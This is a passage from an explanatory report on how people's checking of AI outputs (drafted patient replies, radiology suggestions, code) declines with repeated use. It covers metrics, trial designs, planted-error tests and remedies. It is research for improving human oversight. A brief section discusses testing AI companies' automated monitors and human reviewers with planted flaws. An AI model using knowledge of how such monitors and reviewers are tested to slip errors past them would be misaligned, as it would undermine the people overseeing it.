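Some hospitals also use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, and physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

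Of the 20 physicians, seven to nine (35% to 45%) left each faulty draft unedited. At least four others changed something in each draft but left the error in place, and they would appear in editing records as having reviewed the draft. Three-quarters of the participants said the drafts were safe.

Light editing can still produce good answers. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who could edit AI-drafted answers changed only 34 of 144. One doctor's reason for leaving a draft alone was that it was "not completely wrong". Yet raters judged this group's answers more accurate, more complete and less harmful than answers that doctors wrote from scratch.

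Both experiments observed physicians over a short period. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers a longer one, using activity logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. The share of AI drafts they used rose from 12% to 20%, but this followed improvements to the AI's instructions, so the drafts had changed.

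*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports on a hospital where clinicians used the draft as a starting point 58% of the time. Those who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of its text. They spent less time writing than people who started from a blank reply but more time reading before they acted, so they were evidently still reading the drafts, and they saved no time overall. No study seems to have tracked how the same clinicians' editing of such drafts changes from their first month to their sixth or twelfth.

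### Does expertise protect against wrong advice?

Researchers can measure errors more easily in experiments on medical images, because they know what each image shows. In a 2023 study summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

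In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with and once without commercial software for detecting aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries). In half of the scans, the software had marked something harmless as an aneurysm.

| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right advice | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong advice | Harmless spots rated clear, without AI | Harmless spots rated clear, marked by AI |
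|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies. When the advice was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as inexperienced ones, but they still did much worse than when it was right. In the aneurysm study, false findings didn't shift very experienced radiologists' ratings on average. But that study had only three radiologists at each experience level, so it is weak evidence that false findings don't affect experts. The mammogram study had an unusually high share of wrong suggestions, so its percentages don't apply directly to clinical practice.

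All three groups read the aneurysm scans faster with AI, by 19% to 28%. The very experienced group's accuracy didn't measurably fall. But Kim and colleagues chose scans to test how people respond to correct findings and false alarms, rather than to aneurysms that the software had missed. Many participants assumed that the makers had designed the software to miss very little, and weren't worried about such cases. They also said that having AI results encourages complacency. Readers who work faster and trust the software more would be likely to overlook an aneurysm it missed, but the study can't show how often.

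Some participants also had reasons other than trust to follow the AI. Two said possible legal consequences would make them feel obliged to follow up an AI finding they doubted.

In both studies, "experience" means experience as a radiologist. Neither study followed people as they got used to an AI system, so an expert who resists bad advice in an experiment might still become less watchful after a year with the same software. Experience could also protect radiologists less against bad advice if regular use of AI erodes their own skill.

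### When routine becomes refusal

For decades, hospitals have used another kind of automated advice, the alerts that appear when a clinician opens a chart or prescribes a drug. Most of these systems follow fixed rules and don't use modern AI, but they show that people can also get used to rejecting automated advice.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and almost no drug alerts. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. At that rate, the share of reminders accepted by a clinician who gets four per visit would be about a third of the share accepted by one who gets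 a single reminder (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

Clinicians were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts repeated an earlier one for the same patient within the same year. The number of patients clinicians saw made no difference, so general busyness doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

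These results compare clinicians with one another. To test for a decline over time, Ancker and colleagues followed 46 clinicians' responses to six newly introduced reminders and found no general fall in acceptance. In an earlier study that they cite, however, clinicians' response to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Repeated exposure can therefore reduce responses, but this doesn't happen with every alert, and the number of useless alerts surrounding an alert may matter more than how long it has been in use.

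Many overrides are sensible. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that clinicians became more likely to override a painkiller alert each time it reappeared. It also notes that the patient may already have been taking the drug without trouble. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of physicians admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. When the researchers removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, prescribing didn't change significantly, which suggests that physicians had missed little by ignoring them.

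People may stop distinguishing between useless alerts and important ones. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on wearable patient monitors, describes staff who ignored alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was deteriorating. Sometimes staff deliberately switched the alarms off.

Both patterns fit the economising account. A clinician learns that she can sign a scribe's drafts if they are usually fine, and dismiss alerts if they are usually irrelevant. She then accepts more of the notes and fewer of the alerts, although she may be reading both less carefully.

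## How to tell neglect from earned trust

If a clinician signs more AI-drafted notes without editing them in her sixth month than in her first, she may have stopped reading them, or the AI scribe may have improved so much that the notes rarely need changes. Her editing record could look the same in both cases. To tell neglect from earned trust, researchers have to know which outputs were wrong, how many of those the user caught, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

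### What acceptance and accuracy leave open

Suppose a user receives 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Early on, she accepts 95% of the right outputs and 50% of the wrong ones. Later, she accepts 99% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 855 of 900 | 891 of 900 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Acceptance rate | 90.5% | 98.1% |
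| Accuracy (right outputs accepted plus wrong ones rejected) | 90.5% | 90.1% |

She lets 40 more errors through but also rejects 36 fewer correct outputs, so a manager who tracked only her accuracy would see almost no change. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly criticizes research on AI-assisted decisions for often reporting accuracy and agreement with the AI but not how much evidence people want before they decide.

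The acceptance rate is ambiguous here, as it was for code completions and pull requests. A rise to 94.1% could mean that the tool's error rate had fallen to 2% and the user judged its outputs as she had before, in which case she accepted 10 errors per 1,000 outputs. It could also mean that the tool was unchanged and she now accepted 97% of correct outputs and 68% of incorrect ones, in which case she accepted 68 errors per 1,000 outputs.

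Whether the change in the table is harmful depends on the cost of each mistake. Let M be the cost of accepting a wrong output and F the cost of rejecting a right one. Leaving aside the time spent checking, the later behaviour is worse if

40M > 36F

or whenever a missed error costs more than 0.9 times as much as a needless rejection. In most professional work it costs far more.

But the user may also have saved time. If each needless rejection takes five minutes and she now spends a minute less on each output, then 36 fewer needless rejections and 1,000 quicker checks save her 36 × 5 + 1,000 × 1 = 1,180 minutes. The 40 additional errors cancel that gain if each takes 29.5 minutes to repair. If each takes an hour, the repairs take 2,400 minutes, about twice what she saved. This calculation applies the earlier threshold for when checking is worthwhile to a change in behaviour instead of a single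 check.

### Sensitivity and the criterion for rejecting

In signal detection theory, the user may have changed in her sensitivity (d′), which is how well she tells bad outputs from good ones, or in her criterion (c), which is how suspicious an output must look before she rejects it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that researchers use the theory to study how people oversee AI. They note that the theory can cover unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but only once researchers have chosen a standard for unfairness.

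*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual formula for the criterion:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

As before, the hit rate is the interception rate, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the user rejects. A user with a higher c needs stronger evidence before rejecting an output.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 10% |
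| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.64 | 1.04 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.82 | 1.80 |

The user has become more reluctant to reject outputs and worse at telling which ones are wrong. If only her reluctance had changed, she would still have caught about 25 of the 100 errors while wrongly rejecting 1% of the correct outputs. So her reluctance accounts for about 25 of the 40 additional errors she lets through, and her reduced ability to recognize errors accounts for the other 15.

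A better tool can justify the reluctance. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives the best threshold for rejecting an output. If the costs of both mistakes are measured against handling the output correctly, the threshold is

β* = (share right / share wrong) × (F / M)

β* is how many times more likely the evidence should be with a wrong output than with a right one before the user rejects the output. If the tool's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the first ratio rises from 9 to 49, so she should require evidence more than five times as strong. In the example, however, the error rate stayed at 10%, so requiring stronger evidence would make sense only if mistakes had become less harmful or she had rejected outputs too readily at first.

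People adjust their criterion this way when they search images for rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rarer, the criterion shifted towards answering "nothing there" by about 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest shifts tended to come from small studies. Shifts were also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, which rarely happens in professional work.

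These experiments didn't involve AI drafts, but they suggest that if interception falls while d′ holds steady, she may only be adjusting to rarer errors. A fall in d′ is more worrying, though it could also mean that the remaining errors are subtler or that she has lost skill. It can even be acceptable if she reads faster and the errors she misses are trivial.

More acceptance can also improve decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person who forms an opinion on a yes-or-no question and then sees the AI's answer. Suppose the person alone is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent of the AI's. When the two disagree, a cautious person follows 50% of the AI's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. A more accepting person follows 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Both people are equally good at telling right advice from wrong (d′ = 1.28).

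| Accuracy of the AI alone | Cautious person with AI | Accepting person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| 70% | 84.6% | 80.6% |

With the better AI, the accepting person makes fewer than half as many mistakes, despite following half of its wrong advice, but the same habit does harm with the worse AI. Nobody could tell from the person's behaviour which was happening without knowing how accurate the AI was.

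### Separating exposure from other changes

Signal detection describes how a user's decisions have changed but doesn't show whether the cause was repeated use of the AI, more professional experience or different work. To isolate the effect of repeated use, *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) compares people on the same date who have received different amounts of AI assistance by then.

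Suppose that in month six, people who have never had AI assistance make the right decision 80% of the time. People using it for the first time reach 88%, and people who have had it throughout reach 84%. People who had it until month five but now work alone reach 77%. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, which in this example are:

| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Assisted throughout, against never assisted | 84 − 80 = +4 points |
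| Immediate | Assisted for the first time, against never assisted | 88 − 80 = +8 points |
| Habituation | Assisted throughout, against assisted for the first time | 84 − 88 = −4 points |
| Skilling | Assisted until now and then unassisted, against never assisted | 77 − 80 = −3 points |

The first three are linked by an identity:

global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

An ordinary trial would compare people who always had the AI with people who never did, and find a benefit of four points. It would not show that long-term users had lost half of the benefit that first-time users get. It would also not show the negative skilling effect, which suggests that people had become worse at working alone.

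The habituation effect covers more than habituation itself. It includes anything that long exposure does to decisions, such as teaching people where the tool goes wrong. Its sign is most informative alongside the other two:

| Immediate | Habituation | Global | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | The AI helps at once, and more with exposure |
| + | − | + | It helps at once, but exposure removes part of the benefit |
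| + | − | − | It helps at once, but exposure turns the benefit into harm |
| − | − | − | It harms at once, and more with exposure |
| − | + | + | It harms at first, but people learn to benefit from it |
| − | + | − | It harms at first, and exposure reduces the harm without removing it |

Neglect should produce a negative habituation effect, but so should learning to ignore good advice, as clinicians may do with alerts. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing people afterwards to distinguish the two. Hit and false-alarm rates would also help distinguish them, because neglectful users accept more wrong advice, while users who ignore the AI reject more correct advice.

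The result also depends on which outcome researchers measure. If they measure only accuracy, a user who saves an hour a day but makes one trivial mistake as a result will show a negative habituation effect. They have to count the time she saves as well before they can call that neglect.

The framework also splits a change over time into two parts. In the first month, nobody has had earlier exposure, so the global effect equals the immediate effect. Suppose both are +10 points then, and by month six the global effect has fallen to +4 and the immediate effect to +8. Two of the six points lost from the global effect come from the fall in the immediate effect, which reflects whatever else has changed, such as people's growing professional experience or a different mix of cases. The other four points are the habituation effect.

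### Staggering who starts and who stops

To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. Hospitals already use stepped wedge trials, in which groups start a treatment at different times. The double version adds groups that stop at different times, and researchers assign people to groups at random. With four periods, it looks like this:

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
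|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Never | – | – | – | – |
| Starts in 2 | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Starts in 3 | – | – | AI | AI |
| Starts in 4 | – | – | – | AI |
| Stops in 2 | AI | – | – | – |
| Stops in 3 | AI | AI | – | – |
| Stops in 4 | AI | AI | AI | – |

In period 3, the "Always" and "Stops in 4" groups have had the AI from the start, while "Starts in 3" is using it for the first time. The difference between them is the habituation effect. Comparing "Starts in 3" with "Never" and "Starts in 4", which have had no assistance yet, gives the immediate effect. Comparing "Stops in 3" with the same two groups gives the skilling effect. All these comparisons are within period 3, so a busy season or an extra six months in the profession affects every group alike.

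A simpler trial would randomly decide, for each decision, whether the person sees the AI's advice. But earlier assisted decisions can affect later ones. With even odds, everyone gets the AI about half the time, so no one in the trial becomes as used to it as they would if they had it every day. The unassisted decisions also come from people who have recently used the AI, whose unaided skills may have changed.

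Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting bias for three simple models of behaviour. In one, people become more inclined to agree with the AI the more they use it, whether or not it is right. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and constant use would eventually raise the chance of agreement by 20 percentage points. In a long trial with a fair coin, the error in the estimated global effect approaches

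−(1 − 0.5) × (2 × 0.9 − 1) × 0.20 = −0.08

The trial would therefore understate the AI's benefit by eight points. Wang and Baiocchi call this model automation bias, even though people's growing agreement with the AI improves their decisions, because the AI is usually right. In their second model, people learn to agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. If people adapt as strongly as in the first model, the trial would understate the benefit by ten points. In the third model, people trust the AI less each time it errs, and the trial overstates the benefit.

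The double wedge avoids this bias but needs many participants, because each comparison uses only some of the groups. In simulations of growing agreement, it needed more than about 175 participants to estimate the average global effect more accurately than the coin-toss trial when adaptation was strong, and more than about 3,700 when it was weak. The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89 participants. For a small trial meant to estimate only the global effect, an ordinary comparison between people who always have the AI and people who never do is more efficient. But that comparison can't reveal the habituation effect, and neither can the coin-toss trial without further assumptions about how people adapt.

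The review covered 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Every trial included people who used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 (18.6%) examined how the effect of assistance changes with repeated use or whether it lasts after people lose access to the algorithm. Three-quarters took place in laboratories or used invented cases, and the median participant made 28 decisions, which is as many code suggestions as a developer may see in a morning.

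The framework assumes an algorithm that stays the same and recommends one decision, but large language models write long answers that depend on the prompt, and their makers update them. If an update arrives in period 3, the long-term users have formed their habits on the old version, while newcomers have seen only the new one. Colleagues may also tell each other what the tool gets wrong, which gives newcomers some of the benefit of exposure. Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole sites or teams to groups when people influence one another.

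### Planted errors

Even in a well-designed trial, researchers need to know which outputs were wrong. Natural errors may never be noticed, so planting known errors is the most direct way to measure the share that professionals catch.

Many airports already test their screeners this way. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags. The software records whether the screener notices them and gives frequent feedback. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

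At the airport Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the planted threat images. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of these images, they judged 34% to have visible flaws or show an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners might learn to spot fakes instead of weapons, in which case 88% would overstate how many real threats they catch. The hit rate also leaves out false alarms.

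In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and experts checked the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.13. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. The share of errors caught therefore means little without a description of the errors. If a study plants obvious errors in January and subtle ones in July, the share caught will fall even if people check just as carefully. Drawing both sets at random from one pool of errors avoids this.

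The best source for that pool is mistakes the tool has actually made, because a developer who has used an assistant for months may recognise a planted fault as one it would never produce. The mix of errors also matters, because planting only one kind can teach people to look for that kind. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for two rare letters and planted extra examples of only one. Students then found more of that letter but no more of the other. Likewise, a team that plants only refund faults could measure a high interception rate for them and learn little about how well it checks the rest of its code.

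Planting errors more often makes the measurement more precise, but it also disturbs people's normal checking more. A study needs about 150 planted errors at each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 75% to 60%, if each catch or miss is independent of the others. Suppose 2% of the tool's outputs are already wrong. Planting an error in one output in 50 would roughly double the number of errors people meet, and could make them more suspicious. Planting one in 500 would hardly disturb them, but the study would need 75,000 outputs at each date. If each person reviews 20 a day, that is a month's work for almost 190 people.

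Individual scores are unreliable when each person meets so few planted errors. Someone who catches all five of five errors has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding half an error to the number caught and one to the number planted, which gives 5.5 / 6, or 92%. This makes d′ calculable, but one person's score is still unreliable.

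*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) warns that planted-error tests probably overstate how well people detect real problems, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. A constant overstatement would matter little in a comparison over time. But if people get better at recognising planted errors, their measured interception rate could rise even as they catch fewer real errors.

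A planted error that a doctor misses in a note could harm a patient, so the researchers have to remove it before anyone acts on the note. Removing an error in time is feasible for a pull request waiting to be merged, but much harder for a command that an agent runs as soon as the user approves it. Anthropic avoided this problem in its test of permission prompts by changing only the text on the screen.

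Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report the share of planted flaws that get past both their automated monitors and their human reviewers. They say outside testers have already tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Planted-error tests of other users, including the experiments with permission prompts and drafted replies to patients, don't compare the same people in their first and sixth months with a tool.

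### The minimum a convincing study needs

A company could run such a study while introducing a coding assistant. Suppose it has 120 developers and randomly selects 80 to get the assistant in January and the other 40 to get it in July. It plants errors in the work of half the January group in their first weeks, and in everyone's work in July. With four planted errors per developer, each group of 40 provides 160 tests.

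Testing some developers twice shows whether the same people catch fewer errors after six months. The July starters are the comparison group, with the same employer, the same version of the assistant and as much recent professional experience, but no earlier exposure to the assistant. The January developers who weren't tested at the start show whether having seen planted errors before makes a difference. The company doesn't have to take the assistant away from anyone, but it can't measure the skilling effect without groups that stop using the assistant.

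The company also needs to know the assistant's natural error rate at each date, since a drop in errors could justify less checking. To measure this rate, someone would have to audit a random sample of outputs before the developers corrected them. The sample needs about 1,100 outputs at each date to reliably distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 4%. Auditing that many outputs is expensive, which may be why so few studies report the error rate. The audit also identifies correct outputs, which the company needs to calculate the false-alarm rate.

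An easier approach is to watch for warning signs. *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists who use AI to outline organs or tumours on scans, recommends tracking how closely the AI's outlines match the final ones and how long radiologists spend adjusting them. If the match improves and adjustment time falls although the AI model hasn't changed, automation bias may be the reason. Easier scans could produce the same pattern, so a hospital would need to investigate to find the cause.

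Finally, the company needs to measure how much people check, for example by recording the tests developers run, the sources they open and the time they spend reading. If the January group checks as much as the July starters but catches fewer errors, the problem is more likely to be lost skill or misplaced trust in the assistant, and asking people to spend more time checking may not help. If the January group checks less but catches just as many errors, they have learnt to check more efficiently. If they check less and catch fewer, the company can use the audited error rate to estimate how many real errors now get through, and compare the cost of those errors with the time saved.

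## What brings checking back

What restores checking can help explain why it declined. Suppose the billing developer has stopped reading her assistant's suggestions, and one of them breaks the refund logic. If she stopped because the assistant seemed reliable, the bug should make her read them again, at least until enough good suggestions restore her confidence. If accepting them has become a habit, she may read the next few and then go back to accepting them unread.

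Most of the evidence comes from experiments that last a few hours and involve people new to a system. A failure may affect them differently from someone who has used the system routinely for months.

### After a noticed failure

A research group in Berlin ran several experiments in which people supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and suggested a diagnosis. Participants could verify the diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels and flow rates. Each reading disappeared after ten seconds, so the log showed what people looked at and when.

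Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some of their 24 participants to rare failures of an automated decision aid during training, which made those participants check more thoroughly afterwards. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of all participants still followed a wrong diagnosis later.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether this caution spreads to other kinds of failure. During training, half the participants experienced two faults for which the aid raised no alarm. The others were only told that this could happen. In the main session, 80% of those who had only been told missed the first such fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them in training. For the next such fault, the figures were 22% and 18%, so experiencing one failure seems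 to have prepared people better than the warning had.

But participants applied the lesson only to alarms. Both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis at the end. These percentages are rough because each group had about a dozen people. Still, they suggest that a refund bug might make the developer read refund code more closely without changing how she reads anything else.

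Manzey and colleagues then tested how long the effect lasts in 88 engineering students. Half of them saw the aid fail once at the start. The aid then gave either five correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours before giving a wrong one.

| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Had not seen the aid fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
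| Had seen it fail at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, an early failure reduced these errors from 9 in 44 to 2 in 44. Almost all of the difference comes from the half-hour sessions, and the numbers after two hours are too small to show whether the effect lasted.

The students' checking did last. Over the two hours, those who had seen a failure looked at 97.4% of the necessary readings, against 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they didn't check less as it recovered. They may have formed a habit of checking, but the result also fits the economising account. In the earlier example, a user who catches one error keeps going until her 39th check, so 20 correct diagnoses wouldn't be enough to make her stop.

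Experiments with newer AI tools show weaker effects. When an AI began giving misleading answers about short videos, the share of people who checked its answers doubled, but only to about 16%. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, three wrong suggestions at the start made no meaningful difference. This may be because failures are hard to overlook in the Berlin simulation, where a warning light stays red after a wrong repair, whereas a wrong emissions figure looks much like a right one.

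### Measures and how far researchers have tested them

Waiting for a real failure is an expensive way to restore checking. The alternatives differ greatly in how much evidence supports them.

| Measure | Closest test so far | Tested on professionals over weeks? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Online workers, about 15 minutes | No |
| Prompts that change appearance | Students, three weeks | No |
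| Prompts only for risky items | Removal of non-critical drug alerts | Only for drug alerts, and not for the effect on checking |
| Planted errors with feedback | Airport screeners, four years | Yes, as a way to measure detection but not to improve it |
| Accountability for outcomes | Online workers, one session with a small bonus | No |
| Reviewer rotation | Airport screeners, within a shift | No |
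| Audits of long approval runs | None | No, only a proposal |

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A person who has already reached an answer has something to compare the AI's answer with. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea on 199 online workers, who saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

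When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% across the three designs that delayed the suggestion. The delays also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But participants without AI found it 49% of the time, so the delays recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three delayed designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding before seeing the suggestion works better than simply waiting for it.

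Accuracy across all the meals was nearly the same with the delays (57%) as without them (56%). Participants did much better with the delays when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right, at roughly 67% instead of 72%.

Participants also found the delayed designs more complex, and people who enjoy thinking hard tended to benefit more. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, warns that too much of this kind of disruption can add mental load and reduce performance.

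Giving an answer before seeing the AI's may help less when people are unsure, because they may then abandon their answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a more recent experiment, analysed 206 cases in which 27 participants had given an answer that differed from the AI's. They switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% when they were most confident. The analysis was exploratory, and the experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer first.

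For long outputs, deciding first also takes up most of the time the AI was supposed to save. A developer who has to write a function before seeing the assistant's version gains little from the assistant. She could instead write down one expected result, such as a zero balance after a charge and an equal refund, and then test the code against it. No study seems to have tested this simpler check over weeks of professional work.

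### Prompts that change or appear only for risky items

Changing how a prompt looks is meant to counter habituation. In the three-week experiment with app permissions, changing the look slowed the decline in students' caution but didn't stop it. The experiment is still some of the best evidence for any of these measures.

Another approach is to reduce the workload by prompting users to check fewer outputs. Suppose 5 of 100 outputs are wrong, and a filter flags 20 outputs, including 4 of the wrong ones. If each check takes two minutes and finds 80% of errors, a user who checks only the flagged outputs spends 40 minutes instead of 200 and catches an average of 3.2 errors instead of 4. If each missed error takes an hour to repair, she saves 160 minutes of checking but spends an average of 48 more minutes on repairs.

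She may learn to treat unflagged outputs as safe. If an update makes the filter miss a new kind of error, she is in the same position as the participants in Berlin who waited for an alarm that never came, 80% of whom missed the fault. Checking a small random sample of unflagged outputs would give her a chance to notice these errors.

### Planted errors with feedback

A user who stops checking too early may never learn that she was wrong to stop. Planted errors can lead her to start checking again, because the system can alert her when she misses one.

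In the earlier example, the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, but the user's estimate settles near 4%, just too low for checking to seem worthwhile. If 1% of outputs also contain a planted error, and she learns about each one whether she caught it or not, her estimate rises to about 5% and she has reason to keep checking. This assumes she treats planted errors as evidence about the assistant. If she doesn't, she needs another reason to care about them, such as having to retrain after a poor score.

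Airports have used this method for years. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. The images appeared in 2.9% of bags, and screeners learned immediately whether an alarm had been correct. Screeners who caught more planted images were also better at detecting real weapons in covert tests, so the scores reflect real detection even though some images looked unrealistic.

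However, all the screeners worked with planted images, so the study can't show whether the images kept them alert. A reasonably reliable score for each screener required about 100 planted images, spread over roughly 3,400 bags. A developer who reviews 20 outputs a day, one in a hundred with a planted error, would need 500 working days to see 100 of them. For office work, planted errors are therefore more practical as reminders, or for measuring whole teams, than for grading individuals.

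In the United States, clinical laboratories must also process samples whose known results they haven't been told, as Pistillo and colleagues point out.

### Making people answer for outcomes

The economising account predicts that people will check more if they lose more from errors. Suppose the developer loses some of her own time whenever someone traces a missed error back to her. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, a two-minute check that finds 80% of errors is worth making only if she loses more than 25 minutes per missed error. If the assistant is wrong 1% of the time, that threshold rises to 250 minutes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a related result by Bastani and Cachon, who show that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. It adds that even motivated supervisors can review only a limited amount.

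Accountability also depends on someone finding the error and tracing it to the right person, which may take years for a contract clause. And it can encourage the wrong kind of caution. Some radiologists in the aneurysm study said fear of legal consequences would make them follow up AI findings they doubted. The bonus in the experiment by Beck and colleagues had no consistent effect, but it was too small to show much about how professionals act when their job or licence is at risk.

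### Rotation and audits

Yu and colleagues suggested rotating the people who review agents' pull requests. Airports rotate screeners for a different reason. The European Union lets them inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time to keep their performance from dropping. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes, however, that little is known about how performance changes over time. In a 2018 newsletter, CASRA, a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes a study in which screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high, and says that breaks generally help attention.

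This supports rest within a shift, but it is little help in deciding whether a new reviewer should take over after six months. A newcomer might look at the agent's work more attentively, but would know less about the code and would have no more time for each review if the backlog stayed the same.

Yu and colleagues also suggest auditing long runs of approvals, but this requires a sensible definition of "long". If a tool is wrong 2% of the time, a careful reviewer who catches 75% of errors and never rejects sound work still has a 47% chance of approving 50 outputs in a row. Her chance of approving 200 in a row is only about 5%, so a run of that length is stronger evidence of reduced checking. Even then, an auditor has to re-examine some of the approved work to see whether it contains errors.

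*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record, for a random sample of AI outputs, what kind of human review each received, what defects it had, and whether people found them during review, afterwards or in production. These records could reveal a reviewer who approves faulty work even if she occasionally rejects something. The paper rates the feasibility of collecting them as low to moderate, partly because people and AI often write parts of the same output.

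### When the extra step becomes routine

People may get used to the new step as well. *Can't Stop (2026)*, a study of prompts that interrupt endless scrolling through short videos, warns that users may gradually ignore prompts that never change, though the study didn't run long enough to observe this. Many users of coding agents answer permission prompts without much thought.

Requiring reviewers to open the source document doesn't ensure that they will notice an error. In the larger Berlin experiment, 11 students followed the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had looked at every reading needed to see that it was wrong. Four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing".

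The objection is strongest against steps that a person can complete without thinking, such as ticking a box or waiting 30 seconds. It is weaker against planted errors, because a reviewer can't catch them by clicking through. Having people decide before they see the AI's answer falls in between, since a tired user can type anything to get to it. An employer could detect this by tracking how often people's first answers are right. If accuracy falls over the months while the cases stay equally hard, the step has probably become a formality, or people have lost some of their skill.

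Some routines are worth having, too. If the developer automatically runs a good set of tests before accepting anything, the tests work just as well when she isn't paying attention, though they find only the faults they cover.

### When people no longer have the skill

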